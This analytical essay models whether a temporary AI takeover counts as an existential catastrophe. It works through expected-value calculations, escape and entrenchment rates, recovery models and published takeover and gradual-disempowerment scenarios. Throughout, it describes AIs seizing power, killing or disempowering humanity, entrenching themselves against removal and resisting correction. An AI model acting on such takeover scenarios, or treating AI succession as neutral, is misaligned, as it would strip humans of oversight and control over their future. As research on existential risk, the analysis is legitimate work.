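### Wash-out as an argument about AI takeover

Someone who expects wash-out may have no long-run reason to oppose an AI takeover. The Forethought essay argues that AIs which disempowered or even killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of their own, so a takeover would change who runs the future without ending civilisation. Someone who thinks that any civilisation is better than none, but that nobody can predict how good one will be, has no basis for preferring ours to the AIs'.

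People who expect the same value from year 100 onwards whoever is in charge can still oppose the takeover because of what it does to those alive at the time. But they have to regard a permanent takeover as no worse in the long run than a temporary one, which few people who worry about AI would accept.

MacAskill concludes that people who want to prevent takeover for the sake of the distant future already believe in path dependence. He sees no strong reason for them to deny that which country dominates the world this century could also matter.

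One can accept the first of these points without the second. Human societies might converge because humans have similar needs and emotions, while AIs with very different starting values end up somewhere else. MacAskill mentions the possibility that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs, but replies that human-led futures also differ dramatically in value. That may be true, but the position is still consistent. On this view, the takeover would probably have no lasting effect if the successors handed power back to humans, but might have one if they kept power and merely became kinder.

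### Replacement civilisations

The exception for extinction is also open to question, since another civilisation might replace ours. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals didn't, the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation is more than 50 per cent. If no species did, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. These are rough personal estimates. Vasco Grilo's estimate of the chance that another intelligent species would evolve, cited earlier, was well above 99 per cent.

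With both chances at 50 per cent, there is a 25 per cent chance that our part of the universe stays empty. If a replacement civilisation would be as good as ours, the expected loss from human extinction is only a quarter of the value at stake. A new species might need hundreds of millions of years to evolve, so this applies to a future much longer than the base case. If we scale that longer future so that humanity would realise one million units of value in it, the expected loss from extinction is 250,000 units.

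When extinction is the benchmark, as it is for Greaves, this has the odd effect of making it easier for a takeover to count as existential if humanity is easier to replace. Half of 250,000 units is 125,000, so an event that leaves v(t) permanently 12.5 per cent lower is enough to reach the lower threshold. One can avoid this effect by leaving replacements out of the comparison, but then the benchmark no longer measures the full effect of extinction on the world's value.

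An AI takeover may also prevent replacement, as Grilo noted. Successors who kill everyone and remain in control might keep out both aliens and other species. If their own civilisation is worthless, all one million units are lost, four times the loss from an extinction that leaves the Earth to other animals. If the successors die out after 100 years, other species and aliens have another chance, which restores a large part of the expected value even though no human is alive to benefit.

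### Competition and the erosion of values

Competition might make the future converge on an outcome that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives it this way, and his historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or start farming, although early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. A band that refused to farm could change its own fate for a while but not the outcome for the world. A temporary takeover might have just as little effect on where competition finally leads.

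Competition can settle the long-run future in two ways. If technology stops advancing, whatever practices work best at that point may dominate indefinitely. Competition can also change what people value, so that even people who later stop it no longer want what their ancestors wanted. Digital minds could change especially fast, because they could copy and modify themselves. They might lose any trait that doesn't help them at work, just as whales' ancestors lost their feet once feet no longer helped them. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, the traits they lose include consciousness.

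Bostrom includes this erosion of values among his "whimpers". He also describes a race to colonise space, in which selection favours colonists who use all their resources to send out more probes. Those who stop to enjoy what they have settled fall behind. Either process could take a very long time, but he warns that choices made soon might set civilisation on a course towards one of these outcomes, and that the only feasible remedy may be to prevent the process from starting.

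A short transition could start a competition that destroys value long after the transition ends. Suppose that the successors create billions of digital minds that compete for computing power, and then lose control of them. Human government returns in year 100, but the minds keep competing and gradually come to dominate the economy. If nobody would otherwise have created them, the takeover causes all the loss of value from this competition over the rest of the million years.

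If the competition would have happened anyway, the takeover leaves no lasting mark. Suppose competition would have reduced v(t) to 0.1 from year 100 onwards, whatever happened before. The future without the takeover is then worth about 100,000 units rather than a million, and the century lost to the takeover accounts for 0.1 per cent of that, so the competition would be the existential catastrophe, if there is one.

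Assadi thinks people could prevent an evolutionary future only with a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. A world government can ban harmful practices that give a competitive advantage. Powers that coordinate can ban them by agreement, as when fishers at Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing spots and rotated them daily. People can ignore their competitors if defenders have a strong advantage. Remote islanders in the Indian Ocean kept their hunter-gatherer way of life for as long as farmers couldn't reach them by sea.

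If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With illustrative values of 60, 60 and 50 per cent, the bound is 18 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent with equal values, one has to be nearly 80 per cent confident at each step that the condition will hold. Assadi doesn't defend any particular figure, and he says the probability should be lower if extinction or an AI takeover might come first.

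These three conditions are also among those that make lock-in possible. The common objection that societies which refuse to change will lose to those that adapt holds only for societies that have to compete. A world government has no rivals, and a group that nobody can conquer can survive falling behind. After a temporary takeover, values are therefore more likely to last if at least one of the conditions holds, and more likely to erode if none does. The end of the takeover could itself change whether the conditions hold, for example if a single regime broke up into competing states.

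Assadi thinks an evolutionary future could be an existential catastrophe because competitive success is unlikely to match moral value perfectly. This is a weak argument for a large loss, since an imperfect match might remove 5 per cent of the future's value or 95 per cent, and he leaves open how good such a future would be. The remedies are also dangerous. Humans who set up a world government to control competition after the takeover might create a tyranny, which could be very hard to remove because its subjects would have no outside example of a better life.

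### How the transition ends

The way a transition ends affects what people can recover. The table compares four endings.

| How it ends | What it can restore | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans overthrow the successors | Human power, and institutions that people remember or have records of | Resources used up in the fighting, and distant territory still loyal to the old regime |
| The successors return power voluntarily | Human power, with the economy and archives intact | Real independence, if the successors can take power back or have redesigned the humans |
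| The successors reform | Good lives, and worthwhile use of resources | Human power, and any human culture that the successors don't revive |
| The successors collapse | Freedom, if any humans survive | Technology that only the successors could run, and easily available resources |

Those who died are lost in all four cases, unless somebody preserved them in a form that allows revival. Languages and crafts may also disappear if nobody practises them for four generations. Later generations will create new ones, and if these are just as valuable, v(t) can return to one even though the old ones are gone. People who think a lost culture is irreplaceable should set v(t) slightly below one for the rest of the future, and even a small reduction can then add up to more than the 100 units lost during the century.

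After an overthrow, much depends on whether the victors dismantle the surveillance system and the police robots or keep them to prevent another takeover. Bostrom describes a "crunch", in which human life continues but humanity never reaches a posthuman stage. One of his examples is a fundamentalist movement that comes to rule the world and uses surveillance or mind control to stop progress permanently. A movement against all advanced technology might well be popular after a century under machines. If it prevented most of the good that humanity could otherwise have done, its victory would be the existential catastrophe, and the takeover would be one of the causes.

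A voluntary return of power would probably do less physical damage. MacAskill allows that even a world dictator might later give up power or reconsider their values, though he thinks serious reflection is less likely without open debate. Humans would also need some assurance that the return was final. If the successors remain stronger and can change their minds at any time, humans govern only with the successors' permission. The expected value of the future is then lower than it would seem from the good years after 100.

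Reform doesn't require a transfer of power, but it does require the successors' values to change, and the methods that make a regime stable also make this difficult. If the successors keep reloading an original AI to check their aims, they will see every attempt at reform as an error to correct. The stored original could help, however, if it was benign and the successors went bad later. Assadi notes that people might be able to undo a drift in AGIs' goals by resetting them to an earlier state. Resetting the successors this way could end the transition very quickly.

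Collapse is the riskiest ending, because it doesn't put anyone capable in charge. Bostrom is unsure whether a society that lost modern technology would ever regain it. Earlier generations have used up much of the most accessible coal, oil and other resources, which would make recovery harder, though surviving records of how things work would help. If humans survive but v(t) settles at 0.05, about 95 per cent of the future's value is lost, and the takeover is an existential catastrophe at both thresholds even though it lasted only 100 years. If no humans survive either, civilisation may not return until another intelligent species evolves, and in the base case the future will probably end long before then.

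## Judging the case before its end is known

When a takeover begins, nobody can tell whether the successors will fall, reform or rule forever, so any judgment has to be based on probabilities. The calculations here use the expected-value definition with the lower of Greaves's two thresholds, a loss of more than half of expected value.

### Two possible endings

Suppose the takeover either ends after exactly 100 years or never ends. Assume also that any recovery is complete, that permanent rule is worth nothing, and that the future was secure before the takeover, so people expected all one million units.

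If q is the chance that the rule never ends, the expected value after the takeover is (1 − q) × 999,900 units. The takeover is existential if this is less than 500,000. That happens when 1 − q is below 500,000 / 999,900, or 50.005 per cent, so q must be above 49.995 per cent. If no value were lost during the century, the threshold for q would be exactly one half.

The other assumptions matter much more than the lost century:

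| Assumption changed | The takeover is existential if the chance of never ending is above |
|---|---|
| None | 49.995% |
| Recovery restores only 80% of the former value flow | 37.5% |
| Under permanent rule, v(t) is −1 | 25% |
| Under permanent rule, v(t) is 0.4 after the first century | 83% |

Estimating q also requires deciding what recovery includes. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say that a catastrophe avoids an existential outcome only if humans survive, civilisation keeps or regains enough capacity, and people keep or regain meaningful influence over its direction. They warn against multiplying the chances of the three conditions, because the failures may share causes. Suppose that each condition has an 80 per cent chance of holding. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 51 per cent, and the takeover narrowly avoids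 being existential. If the failures always happen together, the chance is 80 per cent. If they never happen together, it is 40 per cent, and the takeover is existential. Classifying this takeover therefore requires some view of how the failures are related, as well as the three estimates.

### A constant chance of escape

Few regimes come with a fixed end date. Suppose instead that the successors' rule has the same chance h of ending each year. The chance that it still holds after t years is (1 − h)^t. Every year of rule costs one unit, so the expected loss is the sum of these chances over the million years:

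1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … = (1 − (1 − h)^1,000,000) / h

If h is 1 in 100,000, the rule is almost certain to end within the million years. The numerator is then very close to one, and the loss is about 100,000 units, or 10 per cent of the future. If h is 1 in a million, there is a 37 per cent chance that the rule lasts the whole million years. The numerator is then 0.63, and the loss is about 632,000 units, or 63 per cent of the future. The loss is half of the future when h is about 1.6 in a million.

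These chances are tiny by human standards. If the successors have a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling each year, someone who lives under them for 80 years has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it happen. Nearly everyone would call that regime permanent, but on average it would take up only a tenth of a million-year future, compared with 95 per cent of a 10,000-year one.

If the chance of escape is 1 per cent a year, the expected loss is 100 units, as in the base case, although there is a 37 per cent chance that the rule outlasts the century. This reassuring result depends on knowing the rate. Suppose people think it equally likely that the rate is 1 per cent and that escape is impossible. They should average the losses in the two cases, 100 units and one million, which gives an expected loss of 500,050 units, just over the threshold. Averaging the rates instead would give 0.5 per cent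 a year and understate the expected loss as 200 units. A serious possibility that escape is impossible adds more to the expected loss than almost anything they believe about the other case.

### Rulers who entrench themselves

Rulers who use their time in power to entrench themselves make escape less likely each year. Suppose the chance of escape is 1 per cent in the first year and then falls by 1 per cent of its value each year, to 0.99 per cent, 0.9801 per cent and so on. The yearly chances add up to 0.01 / 0.01, or one. When each chance is small, the probability of never escaping is close to e raised to minus their sum, where e is about 2.718. Here that is e^−1, or about 37 per cent. If the chance of escape falls by 2 per cent a year instead, the sum is 0.01 / 0.02, or one half, and the probability of never escaping is e^−0.5, or about 61 per cent.

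| Yearly chance of escape | Rule ends within 100 years | Rule never ends | Rule never ends, if it still holds in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |
| Starts at 1%, shrinks by 1% a year | 47% | 37% | 69% |
| Starts at 1%, shrinks by 2% a year | 35% | 61% | 94% |

When the chance of escape shrinks over time, most escapes happen in the first few centuries, so the years lost before an escape add very little. The expected losses are therefore also about 37 and 61 per cent of the future. Only the regime whose chance of falling shrinks faster is existential at the start, and the threshold is a decline of about 1.4 per cent a year. Both regimes have the same 1 per cent chance of falling in the first year, so people living through that year would find them very hard to tell apart.

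The outlook under the regime with the slower decline worsens the longer the regime survives. In its 37th year, the chance that it never ends rises above one half, and the expected value of what remains falls below 500,000 units. No particular event has to happen that year, so a definition that requires a single catastrophic event is hard to apply. Greaves's version with objective chances is easier to apply because it requires only that expected value drop far enough between two dates. On that version, an existential catastrophe occurs between the eve of the takeover and year 37.

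A regime can destroy most of a finite future without being able to last for ever. The Forethought essay describes a government with "lock-in escape velocity", whose periods of rule start at ten years and keep doubling. If it has a 5 per cent chance of falling in each period, it is bound to fall eventually, but the first 17 periods cover the whole million years. Its chance of surviving all 17 is 0.95^17, or 42 per cent. The expected loss is higher, at about 46 per cent of the future, because a government that falls late has already used up much of it. If the chance of falling is 4 per cent in each period, the expected loss is about 54 per cent and the takeover is existential.

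### What people expected beforehand

The examples so far have assumed that the future was secure before the takeover. Suppose instead that war, engineered diseases and other dangers have already cut its expected value to 300,000 units. The successors remove these dangers for good, and there is an even chance that their rule ends in year 100 with a full recovery. The expected value is then half of 999,900, or about 500,000 units. The takeover has raised it by about 200,000 units, despite an even chance that the rule never ends. The takeover would be existential only if it left less than 150,000 units, which would require the chance of the rule never ending to be above about 85 per cent.

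Much depends on whether the dangers return when the successors leave. If they do, a recovery is worth only 30 per cent of 999,900 units. With an even chance of recovery, the expected value is 149,985 units, just under half of 300,000, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe after all.

Under this calculation, the successors also get credit for removing dangers they may have caused. If they spent ten years provoking wars and then imposed peace, the takeover would look like an improvement on the day it happened. One can avoid this by taking the starting value from before the provocation began and judging the whole campaign as one event. Even if the successors didn't cause the dangers, the test compares the takeover only with what people expected. Humans might have been able to remove the same dangers without giving up power.

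Another odd result is that a takeover may not count as an existential catastrophe if people see it coming. The dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow removes 99 per cent of the future's expected value if it comes as a surprise. But if people were already 99 per cent sure it was coming, the expected value beforehand was 1 per cent of a million units plus 99 per cent of 9,999, or about 19,899. When the takeover happens, the expected value falls to 9,999, a loss of 49.75 per cent, which is just too small to count. Most of the expected value was lost earlier, as the takeover became likely. Greaves's remedy for hindsight also works here, if the earlier probabilities date from before people saw the takeover coming.

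### Models of collapse and recovery

Published models of recovery mostly deal with the collapse of civilisation. Arepo's forum post *update an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* uses a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed chances of moving from one to another. Civilisation can be preindustrial, industrial, in a "time of perils" (when it has the technology to wreck itself but no self-sustaining settlements elsewhere), multiplanetary, interstellar or extinct. Arepo separates the present time of perils from later ones because a rebuilt civilisation might face different odds.

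A companion post, *two tools for rethinking existential risk*, provides calculators for such chains. It suggests treating the future as valuable only if civilisation eventually becomes interstellar. In a sample run, the chance of this is 52 per cent now, 27 per cent after a fall to an industrial state, and 23 per cent after a fall to a preindustrial one. The two falls therefore lose 48 and 56 per cent as much expected value as extinction would, so only the second exceeds the threshold. That difference isn't very reliable, since by the post's own account the inputs are guesses. The method is more useful than the numbers because it tests whether civilisation ever reaches a secure future, so a society that regains its old technology and then destroys itself counts as a failure.

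A small chain of the same kind can model a takeover. Each year, the successors' rule has a chance x of ending and a chance y of becoming permanent. Otherwise, the next year begins from the same position. If P is the chance that the rule ever ends, then P = x + (1 − x − y) × P, so P = x / (x + y). If x is 1 per cent and y is 2 per cent, P is one third. If recovery is complete and permanent rule is worthless, the takeover is existential whenever the rule is at least as likely each year to become permanent as to end.

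Arepo's separation of present and future perils matters here too. Suppose that half of all takeovers end, and that civilisation today has a 30 per cent chance of suffering one before it becomes permanently safe. If that chance is the same after a recovery, a takeover halves the prospect of reaching safety. But suppose that a first takeover leaves civilisation more fragile, so that the chance of another is 60 per cent after every recovery. The prospect of reaching safety is then 79 per cent before the first takeover and 57 per cent after a recovery. When the first takeover begins, the prospect falls from 79 per cent to half of 57, or 29 per cent, which is a loss of 64 per cent instead of 50.

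*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures over 1,000 years, with 200 runs of each. A civilisation collapses when its resources run out or a random disaster strikes, then lies dormant before restarting with part of its original resources. One scenario, "Big Brother", is a centralised authoritarian world under resource stress. It has a 0.3 per cent chance of disaster each year, takes about 40 years to recover, and collapses nearly ten times on average. It collapses this often in large part because each recovery restores only 15 per cent of the original resources, enough for 50 years, while the full original resources would last about 333.

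Blanco and colleagues chose the recovery figures to fit each scenario's story, and say the figures don't come from observation. Their equations restore some resources after every collapse, so the model can't show how likely a permanent collapse is. The model also measures how much of the time a civilisation is active, regardless of whether life in it is good. Big Brother counts as active while it oppresses people and dormant after it falls, although its fall might be the start of recovery for its subjects.

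Incomplete recovery and repeated collapse also apply to rule by successors, but a fixed chance of recovery may not. Carlsmith contrasts passive damage, such as nuclear contamination, with AIs that seek power and undermine attempts to stop them. Such AIs could make escape less likely over time, so a model of a takeover needs either a chance of escape that can shrink or a separate state for entrenched rule.

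### Common errors

Suppose that the regime with a 61 per cent chance of never ending falls in year 40. Survivors would be wrong to conclude that people had misjudged it at the time, because events with a 39 per cent chance sometimes happen. The historical record can also mislead, because free historians can exist only if every earlier takeover of the whole world has ended. All the cases they can study were therefore temporary. If they estimate the next regime's chance of ending from those cases alone, they will be too optimistic.

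People also confuse "not yet permanent" with "temporary". Any regime could still fall at any date before the future ends, so we can infer little about how likely escape is from the fact that it remains possible. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against the opposite mistake of calling a loss irreversible because recovery is unlikely or hasn't happened by some chosen date. They ask for an explanation of why the realistic routes back would stay closed. Continued rule is still evidence that escape is impossible. Suppose we start with even odds between a 1 per cent yearly chance of escape and no chance at all. The regime has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 years in the first case and is certain to in the second. If it does last 100 years, the probability that escape is impossible rises from 50 to 73 per cent.

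The same confusion can affect how people read estimates of AI risk. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and later at more than 10 per cent. That estimate covers only cases where AIs *permanently* disempower nearly all of humanity, so the chance of a takeover of any length could be higher.

It is also a mistake to judge each takeover as if it were the only one. A single takeover with a 1 per cent chance of never ending reduces the expected value of a secure future by about 1 per cent. Suppose that one happens every 1,000 years, and that each lasts a century unless it is permanent. On average, the hundredth is the permanent one. Each interval contains 900 good years, so the whole future is worth about 90,000 units, 91 per cent less than a secure one. No takeover in the series would be existential compared with what people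 expected just before it, because they already expected the others. But if the first takeover caused the rest, it caused the whole 91 per cent loss.

Planners can go wrong by looking only at the chance of recovery. The risk of a permanent takeover is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance of not recovering from it. Suppose a takeover is 10 per cent likely and 60 per cent of takeovers would end, which makes the risk 4 per cent. A new safeguard then prevents half of the takeovers that would have ended and a quarter of those that wouldn't. A takeover is now 6 per cent likely, and half of those remaining would end. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, recovery can become less likely while the risk of a permanent takeover falls, here from 4 to 3 per cent.

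## Classifying published scenarios

Published takeover scenarios seldom include the figures these calculations need, so readers have to supply some themselves. The verdicts below assume that the future lasts one million years and is worth one unit a year, that every mind that can feel counts, and that a takeover is an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than half of the future's value.

### The Age of Em

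In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts a world in which "ems", emulations of particular human brains running on computers, do almost all the work. An em remembers its human life and can do a human's job. Ems are cheap to copy, so competition between copies drives wages down to about the cost of running one, and ems spend most of their waking hours working. Biological humans can't compete for jobs. They live away from the em cities, on income from property and shares they already owned.

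Hanson expects the em economy to double every month or so and the era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it. But a typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so two calendar years would feel like about 2,000 years to the ems.

Measured in calendar time, the loss is very small, at most two units in a million even if v(t) fell to zero. The ems' own experience could count for much more. If there are as many ems as there are people now, and a year of an em's experience is as good as a year of ours, the ems add 2,000 units in two years. If each of those years is as bad as ours is good, they subtract 2,000 units, or 0.2 per cent of the future. Cancelling half the future would take about two trillion ems who were miserable for the whole two years. An economy that doubles every month could go from eight billion ems to two trillion in eight months, so that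 number is possible. The misery is less likely, because Hanson's ems are poor but need never be hungry, ill or in pain.

The em era is therefore not an existential catastrophe. It may not be a transition in the sense used here either, because things may not go badly. In a bad century, people now alive would lose all their remaining years, but in the em era someone with 40 years left would lose at most two, provided that humans keep their lives and property.

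A different assumption about what follows the ems' era could reverse the verdict, and Hanson doesn't try to forecast what follows. The ems have 2,000 years of their own time to settle who holds power after them, while humans have two years to react. If the ems' heirs have worthless aims and nobody can remove them, nearly everything is lost. Judged by expected value, the era counts as an existential catastrophe if the chance of this outcome is above about one half.

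### Bostrom's shrieks

Bostrom calls a future a "shriek" if posthumanity arrives but is only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". The takeovers mentioned at the start, by a self-improving upload and by a badly programmed superintelligence, are shrieks. The upload gets far ahead because each improved version is better at designing the next. An intolerant world government can also be a shriek, perhaps one formed by a small group that chose the first superintelligence's goals.

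None of these regimes has an end date, but Bostrom's definition of a shriek doesn't mention permanence, although his definitions of crunches and whimpers require a permanent or irrevocable outcome. A narrow posthuman regime that fell after 100 years would therefore fit his definition of a shriek but not his general definition of an existential risk, which requires a permanent loss. Since he presents shrieks as one kind of existential risk, it makes more sense to assume that they must be permanent too.

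Suppose the upload realises 1 per cent of what was possible, so that v(t) is 0.01, and full recovery follows its fall. A century of its rule would destroy 99 units. It would have to rule for about 505,000 years to destroy half of the future.

Whether recovery follows depends on what the ruler did to everyone else. If an upload only kept others from uploading, billions of people would remain after its rule, with access to whatever it invented, and they might become posthuman sooner than they would have without it. A superintelligence may leave nothing behind. Bostrom imagines one told to solve a mathematical problem that turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device. If it found the answer in year 100 and switched itself off, its rule would end, but v(t) would stay at zero.

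Judged by the value actually lost, a shriek that ends is therefore not existential if people and the resources they need outlast the ruler. By expected value, the takeover would probably be existential at the start, because people facing a mind far more intelligent than their own would have little reason to expect its rule to end.

### Influence lost by degrees

A takeover is harder to date if no mind seized power. Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, "the point where we failed". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view of AI risk and defends an "accumulative" view alongside it. On the accumulative view, AI causes a series of smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. These interact and gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and people's trust in each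 other. Eventually a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next, and civilisation collapses beyond recovery.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over economies, states and cultures. These systems serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, there is less pressure on the systems to respond to what people want. The paper argues that existing incentives could cause this without a hostile AI, a final shock or any single transformative advance in AI, and that the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible.

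Neither account says how long the process would take, and its start would be hard to date. The choice of start date has little effect on the measured damage. Suppose human influence declines steadily to nothing over 100 years, stays there for 50, and recovers steadily over another 100, and that v(t) moves in proportion to it. The area under the curve falls by 150 units, or 0.015 per cent of the future, whichever year is chosen as the start.

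Definitions that judge a single event are harder to apply here, as they are to rulers who slowly entrench themselves. If each year's changes remove 2 per cent of the remaining expected value, no single year's loss comes near either of Greaves's thresholds, but more than half of the original expected value is gone by the end of year 35.

In Kasirzadeh's version, either the long erosion or the final shock could count as the catastrophe. Suppose that a healthy society hit by a certain kind of shock has a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing for good, and that decades of disruption raise this to 80 per cent. If such a shock is bound to come, the erosion has already destroyed about 80 per cent of the expected value by the time it arrives, so Ord's single decisive moment is very hard to find. If there was only ever a 10 per cent chance of such a shock, the erosion destroys about 8 per cent of the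 expected value and the shock then destroys 78 per cent of what remained, so there is a single decisive moment.

Both papers describe a permanent loss, so the outcomes they warn of could be existential on any definition that covers more than extinction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts and points out that both assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while humans lose power. If that assumption is false, disempowerment could be temporary. AI development needs chip factories, power stations and paying customers, and a society whose institutions are failing may not be able to supply them. If AI systems then broke down for lack of maintenance, firms and governments would need human workers again, and those workers would regain some bargaining power. But the same breakdown could be the shock that Kasirzadeh fears, so an interruption doesn't guarantee a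 recovery.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate decisions and remain able to take them back, so humans have not necessarily lost control in a world where AIs make most decisions. It would also be a mistake to infer human control from formal authority, which officials could keep long after losing any practical ability to use it.

Even a permanent loss of influence might not be existential if the people who lost it were prosperous. If v(t) settled at 0.9 instead of 1, the future would lose only a tenth of its value. But if free humans would eventually have raised v(t) to 100 and their AI-run institutions kept it at 1, the future would lose about 99 per cent of its value, even though nobody living in it would call it a disaster.

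### The Growiec and Prettner model

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for the growth that AI could bring. Their model concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. The chance of doom, which they define as human extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

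p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives in a given period, and p₂ is the chance that it takes over if it arrives. If it takes over, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. If they don't, p₄ is the chance that the AI is "non-corrigible", meaning that it cannot properly correct its goals as circumstances change. With all four at 50 per cent, the two terms are 12.5 and 6.25 per cent, and p(doom) is 18.75 per cent. Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert who had estimated the four chances separately, so all the values they use are illustrations.

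The good outcome, which they call cornucopia, is a takeover by an AI whose goals are right and stay right. They describe five ways to miss it. The AI may not care about humans at all, or its idea of human welfare may be too narrow or too wide. It may overlook harmful side effects of growth that build up over time. Or it may stop working.

They measure welfare from the moment of takeover as

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(C(t)) M(t) dt

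C(t) is consumption at time t, as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and u(C) is the welfare that people get from it. M(t) is the chance that humans still exist at that time, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The function u depends on θ, which measures aversion to risk:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

When θ is one, this becomes log C, which has no upper limit. When θ is two, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, it becomes 1 − 1/C, which never reaches one however much people consume. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year. The table assumes that consumption grows by 30 per cent a year after a takeover and that the discount rate is 3 per cent.

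| What the planner would accept | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of immediate extinction | 45% | 0.001% |
| Earliest date for certain extinction | 42 years after takeover | 379 years after takeover |

Even when θ is one, the planner would permanently give up 87.5 per cent of annual consumption to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction and guarantee cornucopia.

The very low tolerance in the right-hand column depends on initial consumption as well as on θ. The published figures correspond to an initial consumption of about 47,000 times the survival minimum. When θ is two, welfare at that level is already within about 0.002 per cent of its ceiling, so further growth adds almost nothing. If people started at ten times the minimum, an extinction risk of about 5 per cent would be acceptable under the same formulas.

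This method can't be used directly to classify a takeover as existential, because it compares building the AI with not building it and gives the distant future little weight. At a 3 per cent discount rate, if welfare stays constant, the years after year 100 account for about 5 per cent of total welfare in the model. Extinction in year 100 would remove that 5 per cent, but it would remove 99.99 per cent of the value in the base case. The model also counts only human welfare, so it assigns no value to anything the machines do after extinction.

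Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible because AI's capabilities grow so much faster than people's. That is a good reason to doubt that humans could take power back by force, but the AI might still stop working or step down.

Side effects of growth can make even a limited period of AI rule an existential catastrophe. In the model, the yearly risk of extinction is m(t) = ε log C(t), where ε sets how dangerous growth is. The AI's subjects grow richer every year they survive, so the risk keeps rising. If the rule never ends, extinction is eventually certain. Suppose instead that the rule ends on a known date, that the danger ends with it, and that any survivors recover completely. If ε is 0.00087, about the highest value that the planner would accept with θ close to one and the growth and discount rates above, humanity has only an 11 per cent chance of surviving a century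 of AI rule. The takeover therefore removes almost 90 per cent of the future's expected value. At that level of danger, any rule expected to last longer than about 45 years is existential from the start.

If the AI stops working, the period of domination may have been good, but people are left depending on machines that they don't understand and can't operate without the AI. Growiec and Prettner expect them to rebuild what they can, perhaps from a primitive level and amid widespread violence, and say that this "may or may not be an existential threat". Two centuries at zero followed by full recovery would mean a loss of 200 units, or 0.02 per cent. As with any collapse, whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether people can recover, which here requires that they kept the skills and tools to live without the AI.

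The formula for p(doom) leaves out this kind of recovery because it counts every non-corrigible AI as doom. If humans recovered in half of those cases, the estimate would fall from 18.75 per cent to about 15.6 per cent.

### Successors who flourish after humans die out

In the fifth scenario, successors kill or outlive every human and later build a flourishing civilisation. The loss depends on how long they take. If they do nothing worthwhile for 10,000 years and then realise one unit a year, the future loses 1 per cent of its value. Destroying half of it would take a delay of more than 500,000 years, so a shorter delay isn't existential by the value actually lost. But on the day the last human dies, nobody knows whether the successors will ever flourish. If the chance that they soon will is less than about even, the takeover is existential by expected value, even if it eventually goes well.

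The loss is total if only *Homo sapiens* counts or if nobody in the new civilisation feels anything. On Bostrom's definition, humanity hasn't gone extinct, because Earth-originating intelligent life continues. Yet he lists a superintelligence that annihilates humankind among the "bangs", which he defines as sudden disasters in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct. Taken literally, this is inconsistent, since the superintelligence is intelligent and comes from Earth. He may have been thinking of a machine with nothing worth preserving, in which case his example has little bearing on successors who live well. Kasirzadeh writes of risks to "humanity", but explains that this choice is pragmatic and doesn't lessen the moral importance of other sentient beings.

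### Four endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to sort such scenarios by how they end. Extinction means no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. A population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct, though it may soon be. Irreversible civilisational collapse means humanity permanently loses the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation, even if people survive. Permanent disempowerment means humans lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it, even if they are numerous and rich. A disaster that avoids all three is recoverable. Recovery may take centuries and doesn't have to restore present-day institutions.

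The endpoints can overlap and needn't occur in a particular order. The state of the world at one moment isn't enough to tell which endpoint it has reached, because two societies may have suffered equal losses while only one can still rebuild. For a temporary takeover, the most important rule is that a "finite interruption of control" doesn't count as permanent disempowerment.

The scheme also makes room for gradual scenarios, which estimates of catastrophe can miss. It divides existential risk into two parts:

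P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe)

Suppose that a worldwide AI catastrophe is 10 per cent likely, that half of such catastrophes would lead to one of the three endpoints, and that there is a 3 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe. The total existential risk is then 8 per cent, but someone who counted only catastrophes would estimate it at 5 per cent.

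These rules settle some of the five cases. An em era that leaves humans alive and in charge of their future is at worst recoverable, and so is a shriek that ends with people able to rebuild. The scheme doesn't measure suffering, so two trillion miserable ems wouldn't change the classification. Gradual disempowerment remains unclassified because the rules don't determine whether people would have a realistic way to regain control.

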